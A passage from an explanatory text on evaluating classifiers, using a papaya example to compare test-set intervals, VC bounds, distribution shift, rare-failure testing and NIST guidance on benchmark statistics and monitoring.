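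In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance on statistical models for benchmark results, with an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to the news site Executive Gov, the guidance separates accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Asking the same 100 questions ten times measures accuracy on those questions more precisely, but it doesn't add any new ones. NIST recommends a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the sources of variation. A separate NIST draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors.

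### Changed sources and rare failures

The VC bound and the test-set interval both assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If 5% of a shipment comes from another island and the rest from the usual source, the error rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points. If the whole shipment comes from the other island, neither method limits the increase. On ImageNet, 50,000 test images give a margin of only 0.6 points for one classifier, but accuracy fell by more than 11 points on new images collected by the same procedure. A larger test set from the old source would not have revealed the drop.

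Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on NIST's draft guidance, points to a similar problem with AI agents. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models and a growing number of reports that agents perform worse in use than on benchmarks. In a second publication, from March 2026, NIST describes tests before release as valuable but sees a growing need to monitor AI systems in use. For the papayas, monitoring would mean tasting a random sample from each new shipment.

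A test can miss rare failures even when the data source stays the same. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test examples without a single failure. For linear rules on 20 measurements, the VC bound would require about 13 million training examples, all classified correctly, to give the same guarantee.

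A low error rate can also hide a group on which the classifier always fails. If 5% of papayas belong to a variety that the classifier always gets wrong, its overall error could still be 9%. When the newcomer knows which variety matters, collecting and testing papayas of that variety separately is more efficient. Neither a separate test nor a bound on the average error helps much with failures that nobody has thought of.

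### Where the VC dimension is the right tool

The VC dimension is useful for questions about a whole class of classifiers, which come up before training or while the choice of classifier is still open. A finite VC dimension proves that a class of yes/no classifiers is learnable, which no test on one data set can prove.

It also helps with planning how much data to collect. For linear rules, the bound guarantees a margin of 5 points with about 86,000 examples when there are 20 measurements, and about 166,000 when there are 40. The test in the worked case suggests that far fewer would be enough, so these figures are cautious upper limits. The more useful result is that doubling the measurements roughly doubles the examples needed for the guarantee.

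A third use is to cover many classifiers at once, including one that will be chosen later. Suppose a trained network gives each papaya a score, and the newcomer wants to use held-out papayas to choose the cut-off above which to answer "tasty". Training has fixed the scores, so the possible classifiers are one-sided thresholds, which have VC dimension 1 however many weights the network has. With 10,000 held-out papayas, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for all cut-offs at once, compared with 1.4 for a single cut-off chosen in advance.

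| Question | Tool |
|---|---|
| How often will this fitted classifier err on new examples from the same source? | Unused test set with an exact binomial interval |
| How well does this training method work when data are scarce? | Cross-validation, with an interval that allows for dependence |
| Which of two fitted classifiers is better? | Paired comparison on the same test examples |
| Can some method learn this class, whatever the source? | Whether the VC dimension is finite |
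| How does the amount of data needed grow with the class? | VC dimension |
| What margin covers every classifier in the class at once? | VC bound or Rademacher complexity |
| Will the classifier work on a different source? | New labelled examples from that source |
| How common is a particular rare failure? | Large or targeted test for that failure |
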